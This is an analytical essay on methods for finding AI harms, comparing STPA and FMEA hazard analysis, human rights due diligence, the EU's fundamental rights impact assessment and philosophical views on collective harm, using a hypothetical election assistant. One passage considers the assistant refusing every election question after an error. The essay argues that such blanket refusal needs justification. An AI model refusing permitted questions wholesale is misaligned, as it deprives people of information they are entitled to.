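Rismani and colleagues similarly recommend that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, carry out PHASE, their adaptation of STPA for AI, and compare their lists. Their own three case studies had a single lead analyst, whose work the co-authors reviewed. The lead analyst also checked the hazards with subject experts and against published research, which can catch mistakes but does not show what another analyst would have found.

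The evidence for PHASE is also more limited than its three case studies suggest. The storyboard case reuses material from the 2023 image-generator study, including the same counts of unsafe control actions, so only the sepsis and insulin cases are new. The lead analyst met two researchers every month for eight months about the insulin software, but held only one preliminary meeting about the sepsis model, with its developer and a data scientist, and then relied mainly on a published article. That limited input may help explain why nobody listed unequal accuracy between groups of babies as a loss.

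Students in a graduate course on responsible AI piloted Rismani and colleagues' PHASE guideline, and the researchers used their feedback to improve it. This was useful because companies need a method that people other than its inventors can follow. But feedback on a guideline mainly shows where the instructions are confusing. The researchers would need a different exercise to learn whether the students found the same hazards as one another, or found any that they would have missed without PHASE.

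### No comparison with ordinary brainstorming

None of these studies had a comparison group, so it is difficult to tell how much of each study's findings came from the method and how much from thoughtful people spending a long time on the subject. The simplest comparison would be with people of similar experience who spend the same ten hours brainstorming about what could go wrong. Another would be with assessors who start from a list of human rights and the people affected.

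Rismani and colleagues compared the image-generator findings with published research. They took a match as a sign that a finding was sound, and counted findings without a match as new. Both results favour the method, so the check cannot distinguish a good new finding from a far-fetched one. The researchers acknowledge that full validation is hard because the failures on the list have not happened yet.

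Millions of people have used image generators since 2023, so someone could now compare the original list with the complaints, audits and incidents that followed. The comparison would be imperfect because complaints are a poor way to find diffuse harms, but it would at least show how many of the noticeable failures the analysts predicted.

### A language model makes a longer list

STPA may miss a harm because nobody thinks of the person who would suffer it. In 2025, some researchers tried using a language model to widen the list. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, carried out a modified STPA of an assistant that recommends hiking trails, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They designed prompts that encouraged the model to consider indirect and less common stakeholders. The numbers grew quickly:

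| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders | 20 |
| Losses | 145 |
| Hazards before merging | 1,159 |
| Hazards after merging | 50 |
| Hazards they designed controls for | 3 |

Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Some were quite specific. For example, the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas, where each walker does little damage but thousands could follow a popular recommendation. It might also give users no way to withdraw consent or see their data, which concerns their data protection rights. Hong and colleagues write that they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the systematic analysis.

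This could help with the election assistant. A model prompted to look for people affected indirectly might well suggest a candidate who has never used the assistant as one of them, and the analyst could then add the loss of a fair hearing to the list of harms.

Harms can be lost when the analyst shortens the list of hazards. Hong and colleagues reduced 1,159 hazards to 50, merging about 23 into each one on average. They used GPT-4o for this too, with a person supervising how finely to divide the hazards. One merged entry combines poor personalisation, a lack of customisation and a failure to adapt to users' preferences. Merging these is harmless for hiking trails, but in an analysis of the election assistant, an analyst tidying the list could easily merge "more wrong answers in a minority language" into "wrong answers" and lose harm C. One precaution would be to keep hazards separate whenever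 they affect different groups, even if the wording is nearly the same.

Hong and colleagues present this as a position paper with one worked example. They did not ask other developers to use the process or measure how many of the 1,159 hazards were realistic. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably write better entries and sort them more carefully, but this example already had plenty of ideas. Hong and colleagues warn that the analysis soon becomes unmanageable and can feel like a bureaucratic exercise, and they want developers to keep judging which hazards are severe and what to concentrate on. They also worry that developers without safety training may carry out a more superficial analysis once a model makes it easy.

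### Why companies might not adopt these methods

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They were 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers. The interviewer asked about their current practices, introduced the hazard analysis methods FMEA and STPA, and recorded their first impressions.

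The interviews suggested that either method could bring some structure to risk management that was often disjointed and inconsistent. They also revealed serious obstacles to using the methods in such a fast-moving industry. Hong and colleagues, summarizing this and related research, mention the need for better incentives, more resources and managers who understand and support the work.

A smaller study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), was more pessimistic. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners and instructors for half an hour each and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Teams had little incentive to use them, development was fast, and people underestimated the effort needed to build robust systems.

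Both groups of interviewees were small, and the researchers recruited them largely through their own contacts and referrals. Most of the 30 practitioners already worked on responsible AI and had a professional interest in seeing such work succeed, so one would expect them to welcome a more systematic method. Their doubts are therefore more informative than their approval. The near absence of engineers is a bigger problem, because engineers would have to supply much of the information for an FMEA and then fix what it found. The study included only two, too few to represent engineers in general.

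The interviews also took place more than four years ago, before the release of ChatGPT. Companies now release models faster, which strengthens the objection about time, although AI tools can save some time by doing part of the paperwork. Neither change gives a team a reason to look for harms that no customer has reported.

It is hard to judge from the published cases how much work an analysis takes. Ten to twelve hours is not much for a company that spends months on a product, but this figure leaves out the workshops and interviews that came first. An analysis also goes out of date. In the image-generator study, Rismani and colleagues advise teams to update both FMEA and STPA whenever the system changes significantly. The revised version of PHASE adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. Harm B could arise this way. For example,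 an update meant to shorten the assistant's answers might drop the qualifications from its descriptions of one party more often than another, and an analysis done before the update would give no warning of this.

The published analyses of image generators, facial recognition and prescription scores identify hazards and propose requirements, but they don't report measurements of harm before and after a change, so they don't show whether the work reduces harm. Testing this for the filter that might delete new words would mean changing the filter, retraining the generator, and checking whether artists who use those words get better pictures.

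## How does human rights due diligence find harms and settle disputes about them?

Human rights due diligence depends less than STPA does on a participant proposing the right loss. The assessor starts with a list of rights that states agreed on long before the product existed, then talks to people the product may affect. Human rights law also provides a test for conflicts between rights, which STPA and FMEA lack. But the results depend heavily on whom the company listens to, and the best recent survey suggests that AI developers rarely listen to anyone who isn't a customer, a user or an expert.

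### From finding a harm to remedying it

*Guiding Principle 17*, reproduced by Global NAPs, sets out the core of human rights due diligence. A company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on the findings, track its responses and communicate how it is dealing with the effects. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) cover remedy in a separate part, under which a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should help to put it right.

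In harm A, an election assistant gives voters the wrong registration deadline. The developer finds that the assistant sometimes retrieves last year's web page, so it connects the assistant to the election authority's current dates, tests deadline questions every day and publishes the error rate. An engineer might stop there after an FMEA. Under the Guiding Principles, the developer also owes a remedy to the people it has already misinformed. Voters can't get back a missed election, so a useful remedy has to come early. The developer could search its logs for conversations containing the wrong date and warn those users while they can still register.

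How much a company owes depends on its connection to the harm:

| Connection | Example for harm A | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The developer's assistant gives the wrong deadline | Stop the harm and help provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | A newspaper puts the assistant on its website and removes the notice to check the official date | Stop its own part, press the developer to fix the rest, and help provide a remedy |
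| Its products or services link it to the harm | A cloud company rents servers to the developer | Use whatever influence it has over the developer |

Harm B, the slight political slant, is hard to place in one of these categories because it may come from years of press coverage that other people wrote. But the developer chose the sources and released the model, so it can hardly deny being involved. An STPA control diagram would be useful evidence in a dispute about the developer's role, since it records who could have corrected the problem and what they knew.

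The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the newest official version of the process for AI, its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The voluntary guidance adds a first step, in which the company builds responsible conduct into its policies and management, and makes remedy the last of six steps. The OECD considers other AI risk frameworks less thorough on remedy and on involving the people affected. OECD Watch, which lobbied for stronger wording, was disappointed that the final text does not identify the many risks to people and the environment. That omission matters for thin harms because a company can follow all six steps and look only for the harms it already knows about.

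### How an assessor works through the rights

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is the "assess" part of this process, applied to a particular product, market or activity. BSR, a business network and consultancy that carries out such assessments for companies, describes the usual procedure in BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025):

1. Define the scope, such as a model, a product or a country.
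2. Get the agreement of the teams whose help the assessor will need.
3. Gather evidence, including research, press reports and the results of technical tests.
4. Interview staff and outsiders, including affected people or those who can speak for them.
5. Go through the internationally recognised rights one at a time and write down how the product could affect each.
6. Judge how severe and how likely each effect is.
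7. Decide what to do, given the company's part in the harm and its power to change things.

A developer could miss harm C, the extra mistakes in minority languages, at the first step by limiting the scope to the majority-language version. Scope also affects how useful the findings are. In BSR's example, an assessment of generative AI as a whole found that outputs may contain toxic content that discriminates against people, which is true but too general to tell a developer what to fix. BSR advises assessors to write more specific statements when the scope is narrower. For the election assistant, a good statement would be that speakers of a particular minority language get wrong answers about registration more often than everyone else.

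The fifth step is the main difference from STPA. BSR's summary list has 29 entries, from freedom from slavery to internet access, and the assessor considers all of them before dropping those that don't apply. Here are some effects that an assessor of the election assistant might write down, compared with the three losses in the STPA example:

| Right | Possible effect | Already among the STPA losses? |
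|---|---|---|
| Political participation | A voter misses registration, or a candidate loses a fair chance | Yes (L-1 and L-3) |
| Access to information, and non-discrimination | Minority-language speakers get more wrong answers | Yes (L-2) |
| Freedom of thought | A slant influences readers who don't know it is there | No |
| Privacy | Stored conversations reveal which party a user supports | No |
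| Disability rights | A blind voter's screen reader cannot read the list of polling places | No |

A good STPA team might have thought of the last three effects, since none is obscure, but it would have needed a reason to consider them. An assessor using the list has to consider privacy even if everyone in the meeting is worried about deadlines.

A hurried assessor using the list could still forget the candidate, because BSR's only example of political participation is voting, although the underlying treaty also protects the right to stand for election. BSR argues that assessors who rely only on ready-made lists of AI risks are more likely to miss effects because of their own backgrounds. That is plausible, but BSR earns money from human rights assessments and doesn't cite a comparison. BSR also concedes that the focus on individuals' rights may leave effects on society as a whole poorly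 covered. This is a problem for harm B, because a slant could make an election less fair without anybody being able to show that it violated their own rights.

BSR addresses part of the problem with what it calls cumulative impacts, which become severe as they repeat or combine. Its example is an image generator that reproduces a gender stereotype. One such image does little harm, but many might contribute to violence against women. An assessor who looked for cumulative impacts would at least not dismiss harm B after reading a single answer.

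### What consultation adds

Speakers of the minority language know things about harm C that the developer doesn't. Suppose the assistant translates "register" as a word that people in one region use to mean signing a petition. A developer who tests the assistant with machine-translated questions might never notice the mistake, but a local community organisation could quickly explain it. The organisation could also say whether voters can get the information elsewhere, which affects how serious the mistake is.

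BSR suggests four places to look for groups that a company might overlook: discriminatory laws, discriminatory customs, circumstances such as poverty or disability, and groups whose members need to stay hidden. It also recommends using these groups to decide which comparisons to make in fairness tests of a model. So for harm C, the consultation should produce a test plan. An engineer can measure the error rates, and the assessor can explain why the test includes those languages.

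Consultation is much less useful for discovering harm B, because readers who don't notice a slant can't report it. Political parties may well report one, but each will probably say the assistant is biased against it, so asking them reveals a dispute but doesn't settle it.

### When two rights conflict

Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. Others can give way under strict conditions, including the right to seek and receive information, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects in Article 19. Courts and UN bodies generally apply four tests to a restriction on such a right:

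- **Legality:** Is there a clear, public rule, so that people can predict how it will apply to them?
- **Legitimate aim:** Does the restriction serve an aim that the treaty accepts, such as protecting other people's rights?
- **Necessity:** Does the restriction work, and would a milder one work as well?
- **Proportionality:** Does the benefit justify what people lose?

Lawyers developed these tests for governments. Companies don't make laws, so assessors usually take the legality test to require a clear, published policy. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, applies the tests in roughly this way.

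The developer, embarrassed by harm A, might make the assistant refuse every question about elections. The assistant would then stop spreading falsehoods about voting, but many people would lose a source of information they were using.

The refusal meets the legality test only if the developer publishes what it counts as an election question. A hidden filter that also blocks questions about the history of women's suffrage would fail. Protecting people's right to vote is a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad publicity is not, and neither is preventing falsehood in general, which is not among the aims in Article 19.

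A total refusal isn't necessary, because a narrower measure would prevent nearly all of harm A. In the example so far, the assistant gives a wrong deadline to about fifty people in five million conversations. The developer could have the assistant refer people who ask about deadlines to the election authority's website and answer everything else, which would leave most of the information available.

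Proportionality matters more if the milder option is unavailable. Most voters lose little when the assistant refuses because they can find the official website, but a voter who relies on the assistant because the official site isn't in their language could lose a great deal. If a flood forced the authority to move polling places the night before the vote, and the developer could not update the assistant in time, a one-day refusal to discuss polling places would probably be justified.

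The tests are less useful for harm B, because they apply to a measure that somebody has adopted, and nobody adopted the slant. An assessor can still apply them to a proposed correction. For example, the developer might require the assistant to mention the same number of scandals for each party. That would serve a legitimate aim, but it would hide information about a party that has had more scandals. Using the same standard to decide which scandals to mention would restrict less information. The tests can rule out a needlessly restrictive correction, but they don't define a neutral description.

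STPA would also reveal the conflict over the refusal. An analyst would record that answering a question can cause someone to lose a vote (L-1) and that refusing can deprive people of equal access to accurate information (L-2). But none of the four steps includes a rule for choosing between the two losses, so whoever is in charge of the product has to decide. That person may treat refusal as the safe option, much as an engineer can often make a plant safe by shutting it down. In human rights law, however, refusal is itself a restriction and needs a justification.

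### Is the test really a rule?

One objection is that words such as "necessary" and "proportionate" are so vague that an assessor can use them to justify almost any result. Judges with the same evidence often disagree about them, and an assessor hired by the developer has an incentive to find the refusal proportionate. The assessor also chooses whom to interview, and the refusal will look much better if they interview only election officials who worry about false information than if they include voters who cannot read the official website.

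In *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Galit Sarfaty argues that technology firms whose software finds human rights risks in companies' supply chains help to interpret the legal duty of due diligence, because they decide what counts as a risk, how severe it is and which risks come first. The research, which includes interviews and case studies of two software providers, also finds that the tools reduce the emphasis on talking to those affected. Although it concerns supply chains rather than chatbots, a company that designs a human rights impact assessment of its own product makes the same choices about risks.

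The best reply is that an assessor who uses the tests has to give reasons that other people can challenge. If the developer claims that no milder measure would work, a critic can build one and count its errors. If the developer claims that voters can easily find the information elsewhere, a community organisation can show that they can't. An STPA team that accepts one loss to prevent another doesn't have to defend its choice in this way. The reply is convincing for necessity, which is largely a question of fact, but weaker for proportionality, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the harm.

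A common standard also has some value even when people apply it differently. In the report that introduced the Guiding Principles (The World and Japan Database, 2011), John Ruggie complained that the field had lacked an "authoritative focal point" on which people's expectations could converge. A small party and a developer may never agree about harm B, but with a shared list of rights they can at least argue about the same question.

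However, outsiders can challenge an assessor's reasons only if they can read them. BSR wrote in February 2025 that it and others had carried out many standalone human rights assessments related to AI, but that nobody had published one in full. Until companies publish their reasoning, the reply to the objection is mostly theoretical.

### Whom AI developers listen to

The evidence on participation is discouraging. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They asked most questions about one system each person had worked on, so that people would report what happened, not what they thought should happen.

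| Group | Said the system affects this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

Four per cent is about five people out of 130. Even if all five worked on systems that affect the public, roughly six in seven of those who said their system affected the public did not involve the public. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. The test could have missed a real difference for the public because there were only five cases, but the gap in the table is large enough to be worrying regardless of the test.

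Developers did consult people who could help them sell the product, most often typical users (58 per cent) and experts in the relevant field (23 per cent). Some affected people don't use the system, such as the candidate in the election example and a minority-language speaker who stopped using the assistant after two bad answers. Harm C may therefore drive away the people best able to report it. A company following BSR's advice could miss these people too, because BSR considers direct contact with affected people difficult and suggests using the company's existing research on its users.

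Another weakness is that people are usually consulted late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42 per cent) and testing how easy the product was to use (41 per cent), and by then the developer has usually settled what the product is for. A minority-language speaker at such a session can report a confusing button, but it is usually too late to ask whether the assistant should answer election questions at all. None of the ten interviewees described deciding a system's purpose with the people who would use it or be affected by it.

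Some interviewees wanted to do better and blamed their managers. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said that management would "do a bit" if bad press was likely to hurt the company's numbers. Eight of the ten said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. The developer of the election assistant, for example, could hear about harm C during an assessment and decide that the minority-language market is too small to justify fixing it.

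The survey covers ordinary AI development, so it doesn't measure how well companies consult people during formal HRIAs. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from a commercial panel of research participants. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it. Kallina and colleagues reasonably conclude that practice elsewhere may be even worse.

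One result suggests that legal requirements could change this. Only 28 per cent gave them as a reason for involving outsiders, but those who did ranked them second in importance among their reasons. Kallina and colleagues therefore recommend stronger legal incentives. The EU has created a legal duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, although the duty is narrower than its name suggests.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

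The EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk AI system. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the FRIA to the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) and explains that the European Parliament secured it as a compromise, because the European Commission's original proposal did too little for fundamental rights. Mantelero describes the AI Act as mainly a product safety law, so the FRIA is a human rights method inside a law closer to the engineering tradition.

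The duty to carry out a FRIA falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, rather than on developers as such. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies it to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. For these deployers, it covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, but not those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services.

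A FRIA must include:

- how the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The third item is broad enough to cover people who never use the system, such as the candidate. But the list doesn't require the deployer to talk to them, measure error rates for each group or explain how it resolved a conflict between rights, so a deployer could fill in every item and still miss harms B and C. The deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, but Article 27 doesn't require it to publish them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights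 obtain documents from that authority when they need them for their work. An equality body could therefore challenge a deployer's reasoning even if the public never sees it.

The election assistant would probably not need a FRIA, so this law would give nobody a duty to look for harm B, the hardest harm to find. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes the relevant entry in Annex III, which covers AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. A developer would say that it intended the assistant to inform voters, and the slant in harm B is unintentional. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples of what is and isn't high-risk, and it may update them, so the assistant could later count as high-risk. Even then, a private company running it would need a FRIA only if the company were providing a public service.

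For organisations that must carry out a FRIA, the most detailed recent guidance is *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which the Commission's research department published in May. It contains a method, separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers, examples of effects on rights and a worked case. But the note is advice for EU-funded research projects and carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. It also predates the summer's changes to the law.

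*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. It divides the assessment into five phases and warns against reducing it to a checklist. Its most important advice is that the assessment should inform the decision to use a system, not merely justify it afterwards. In January 2026, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published a report on assessing high-risk systems. The agency interviewed developers, vendors and users about areas such as education, employment and policing (Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*).

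The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, the only ones that need a FRIA. The Omnibus also lets deployers copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment into the FRIA. This saves duplicate work, but a deployer that relies too heavily on that assessment may focus on personal data and overlook a harm such as unequal accuracy. The Omnibus also permits deployers to use sensitive personal data to look for bias when strictly necessary, but states that they have no obligation to do so.

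If a system is on the market or in use before December 2027, the rules apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that companies are likely to rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the deadline. A bank that starts using a new credit-scoring system in November 2027 would not have to carry out a FRIA for it unless the bank later changed its design significantly.

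## Can either method see a harm that appears only in the total?

Hazard analysis and human rights due diligence can both find a harm that appears only in the total, but only if the assessor adds up the right thing. The election assistant's three harms need different sums:

| How the harm builds up | Example | What the assessor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events accumulate | Harm A: wrong registration deadlines | How many voters the assistant misinforms over the whole period |
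| Effects too small to matter singly add up | Harm B: a slight political slant | What the slant does to public debate as a whole |
| One group does worse than another | Harm C: more mistakes in minority languages | The error rate in each language |

Harm A belongs in the table because nobody can tell from one voter's experience how large the problem is, even though that voter can discover that a deadline was wrong.

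### A one-in-a-million mistake

Suppose the developer has fixed most of harm A, and the assistant now gives a wrong deadline once in every million answers. The developer could fairly call that very unlikely for any one answer, but the chance of at least one wrong deadline in a year is much higher. Gasiola and colleagues compare this ambiguity to a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain. The forecast could mean that it rains on 40 per cent of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40 per cent of this day, which would make some rain almost certain.

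If each of the assistant's answers has a chance p of being wrong, and mistakes are independent, the chance that n answers are all right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of mistakes is np.

| Answers (n) | Chance of at least one wrong deadline | Expected number of wrong deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
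| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |

All four rows describe the same assistant, so the choice of row could move harm A from one end of a ranking to the other.

The expected number of mistakes is usually the better figure to publish. The chance of at least one mistake soon gets so close to 100 per cent that it no longer distinguishes ten victims from ten thousand. Calculating that chance also assumes that mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. If there is a one-in-ten chance that last year's web page stays in the assistant's index, where it would cause 100 wrong answers out of ten million, the expected number is still 10, but the chance of any wrong answer falls to 10 per cent. A developer could honestly report that lower chance even though the bad outcome is ten times the expected number. An assessor should therefore ask for a plausible bad total as well as the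 expected one.

The error rate may be a guess. Gasiola and colleagues warn that anyone who estimates a probability only from observed cases will get zero if there are none, which gives companies a reason to collect little data. A developer who checks 10,000 answers and finds no wrong deadline still can't rule out a rate of about 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would produce about 3,000 wrong deadlines in ten million answers. A cautious assessor could use this upper limit instead of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder for a company to pick the most flattering one.

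Neither tradition requires analysts to calculate this total. A human rights assessor asks how many people the harm could reach but may have no error rate to multiply by that number. The calculation is easy to add because the developer knows roughly how many questions the assistant answers.

### When no single answer does the harm

The same formula does not work for harm B. An assessor would need to know the chance that one slanted answer harms its reader. For most readers that chance may be zero, and multiplying it by ten million would still give a total of zero.

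Philosophers have studied a similar puzzle. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, adapts a case from Derek Parfit in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel the difference, but all thousand together cause terrible pain. Kagan contrasts this with cases that contain a trigger. For example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so 24 out of 25 purchases change nothing and one leads to an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase triggers the order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so each purchase causes one expected death. Kagan suspects that many cases that look like the torture machine contain triggers.

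If slanted answers contain triggers, an assessor could count harm B in the same way as harm A. For example, if one slanted answer in 5,000 tips an undecided voter, ten million answers would change 2,000 votes. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, resists this kind of argument on the grounds that some acts have no chance of making a difference and others have a chance that is practically zero. A blog post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), describes a related point that Nefsky takes from the philosopher Mark Budolfson. A supply chain may have buffers, and someone who knows about them can be confident that one purchase is far from any threshold. A safe parliamentary seat is also a buffer, because 2,000 changed votes there would not alter the result.

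But even an exact count of changed votes would not measure Harm B. Suppose the developer retrains the model so that half the slanted answers favour each party. They might still change 2,000 votes, now 1,000 in each direction, but most of the unfairness between the parties would be gone. Harm B was a harm because the slanted answers all favoured the same party, and that pattern can't be found in any single answer.

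The assessor therefore has to define the loss for the population, as voters losing a fair public debate or a party losing a fair hearing, which is L-3 in the STPA example. That loss also occurs in the safe seat. An STPA team can write it down at the start, and a human rights assessor can record it as a cumulative impact. Someone still has to compare the assistant's descriptions across thousands of answers.

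The developer also has less of an excuse than the people in the philosophers' examples. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes how each person can argue that they have no reason to act differently because their own act won't matter. That argument is weaker for the developer than for a torturer with one switch, because the developer controls the model behind every answer, which is like flipping all thousand switches.

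The excuse applies again if several companies' assistants lean the same way, perhaps because they all learned from the same press coverage. Each company can then say that voters would hear much the same slant without its assistant. Nefsky argues that neither taking part in a group that does harm nor unfairly leaving others to prevent it can explain why a person's act is wrong, unless that act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome. That condition is hard to meet for a driver contributing to climate change, who is one of many millions, but much easier for one of five large AI companies, which could remove about a fifth of the slanted answers by correcting its own model.

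### A disparity leaves no incident to report

Harm C consists of countable mistakes, but counting them can mislead the developer. For example, a system might receive a million questions, one in twenty of them in the minority language, with error rates of 6 per cent in that language and 2 per cent in the majority language. One wrong answer in a hundred might lead to a complaint.

| | Minority language | Majority language |
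|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Wrong answers | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| Complaints | 30 | 190 |

The rate of complaints per question is three times as high in the minority language, but a developer who reads the complaints would see six times as many about the majority language and might sensibly start there. Incident reports usually don't include the rate, because nobody reports the questions that the assistant answered correctly.

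Minority-language speakers received 3,000 wrong answers, 2,000 more than they would have at the majority's error rate. A file of all 22,000 wrong answers would not reveal this disparity unless it also recorded the language of each question and the total number of questions asked in each language.

The assumption that both groups complain equally often is probably generous. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) identifies two obstacles that help explain why. In the "knowledge gap problem", people don't know that an AI system has harmed them or can't prove it. In the "threshold problem", they know but consider the harm too small to be worth challenging. A minority-language speaker who has seen only a few answers, and no figures for anyone else, could easily face both.

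### Do rights allow such sums?

Adding up small burdens fits awkwardly with the idea of rights, which are supposed to protect a person even when many others would gain from ignoring them. Under contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory. In its usual form, people may object only on their own behalf, so they can't combine their small burdens into one larger complaint.

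One of Parfit's cases shows why this is attractive. A doctor can spare one patient 100 days of pain or spare each of many other patients 10 days. Parfit thinks most people would help the first patient, and might do so no matter how many others there were. A contractualist might say that ten million readers' trivial complaints about a slanted answer can't outweigh the complaint of one voter who loses the right to vote.

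Another case in the entry, based on Parfit's discussion, supports the opposite conclusion. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. Comparing individuals one to one favours sparing the person who would suffer the extra day, which seems badly wrong. Contractualists can reply that the complaints are about equally strong, so the numbers may break the tie. That reply doesn't change the result for harm B, because a slightly slanted answer and a lost vote are far from equal.

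The dispute matters less to an assessor than it seems to, though, because refusing to add up small burdens makes a difference only when they compete with a large one. Correcting the slant will rarely deprive anybody of a vote. It will cost the developer money, but that cost is also spread thinly, over shareholders and customers. An assessor who won't add up the readers' losses should not add up the shareholders' either. Harm B also gives a candidate who loses a fair hearing a substantial individual complaint.

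Contractualists have trouble with rare events too. In the encyclopedia's example, a blameless driver kills Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life. The tiny risk seemed worth taking for him beforehand, but after the accident it plainly wasn't. A voter who uses the assistant similarly accepts a one-in-a-million risk of a wrong deadline in return for a useful service. A harder example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and dies when debris falls from an aeroplane. A candidate who never uses the assistant but is harmed by its slant is more like Jeb, so an assessor should not offset that loss against other people's convenience.

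Other philosophers let small interests add up to a right. Joseph Raz's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* sets out, has three conditions for a collective right:

- People's interests justify putting somebody under a duty.
- The interests are those of members of a group in some public good.
- No single member's interest in that good would be enough to justify the duty.

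The encyclopedia gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian can't oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, but all the pedestrians together might. They hold the right jointly, which doesn't require the group to be a separate being with its own interests. Harm B fits this account quite well. It would be unreasonable for one voter to demand that a company compare ten million answers for political slant, but much less unreasonable for the whole electorate to demand it.

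Some philosophers dislike making a right depend on numbers, but the encyclopedia says numbers are hard to ignore when a linguistic minority claims public services in its own language, because providing them costs money. For harm C, this dependence on numbers is a real drawback, since the smallest language communities would have the weakest claims. Non-discrimination is a safer basis because it depends on a comparison between people. The assistant can treat one person worse than others however few people speak that person's language.

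Smuha goes further than Raz and argues that society can suffer a harm that is more than the sum of its members' losses. When a facial recognition system is biased, the person it misidentifies suffers an individual harm, and the people of colour subject to it suffer a collective one. Everyone else, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally. One user's consent doesn't protect the others, and a law that applies only when there is an individual victim may never address the wider damage.

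This describes harm B better than any sum of readers' losses, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever defines society's interests. A government could call criticism of its own record a harm to public debate and press the developer to remove it. The necessity and proportionality tests would help expose that if the assessor applied them to the correction as well as the slant. Smuha accepts that such harms are hard to measure, and suggests breaking an abstract interest into concrete elements, as existing indexes do for the rule of law. For public debate, these might include how accurately the assistant reports each party's policies and whether it uses the same standard for each party's scandals.

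### Systemic risk in EU law

EU law uses the term "systemic risk" for some harms to society as a whole. The term comes from finance, where it means the breakdown of an entire system, as when one bank's failure spreads to others. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare its use in two EU laws and prefer the older one, the Digital Services Act (DSA).

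The DSA lists systemic risks in Article 34 but doesn't define the term. The list covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights (including non-discrimination), elections, civic debate, public health and children. Platforms and search engines must assess these risks if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Harms A, B and C could all come under the list. But the DSA would cover the election assistant only if it were part of such a service, however many voters used it elsewhere.

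Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

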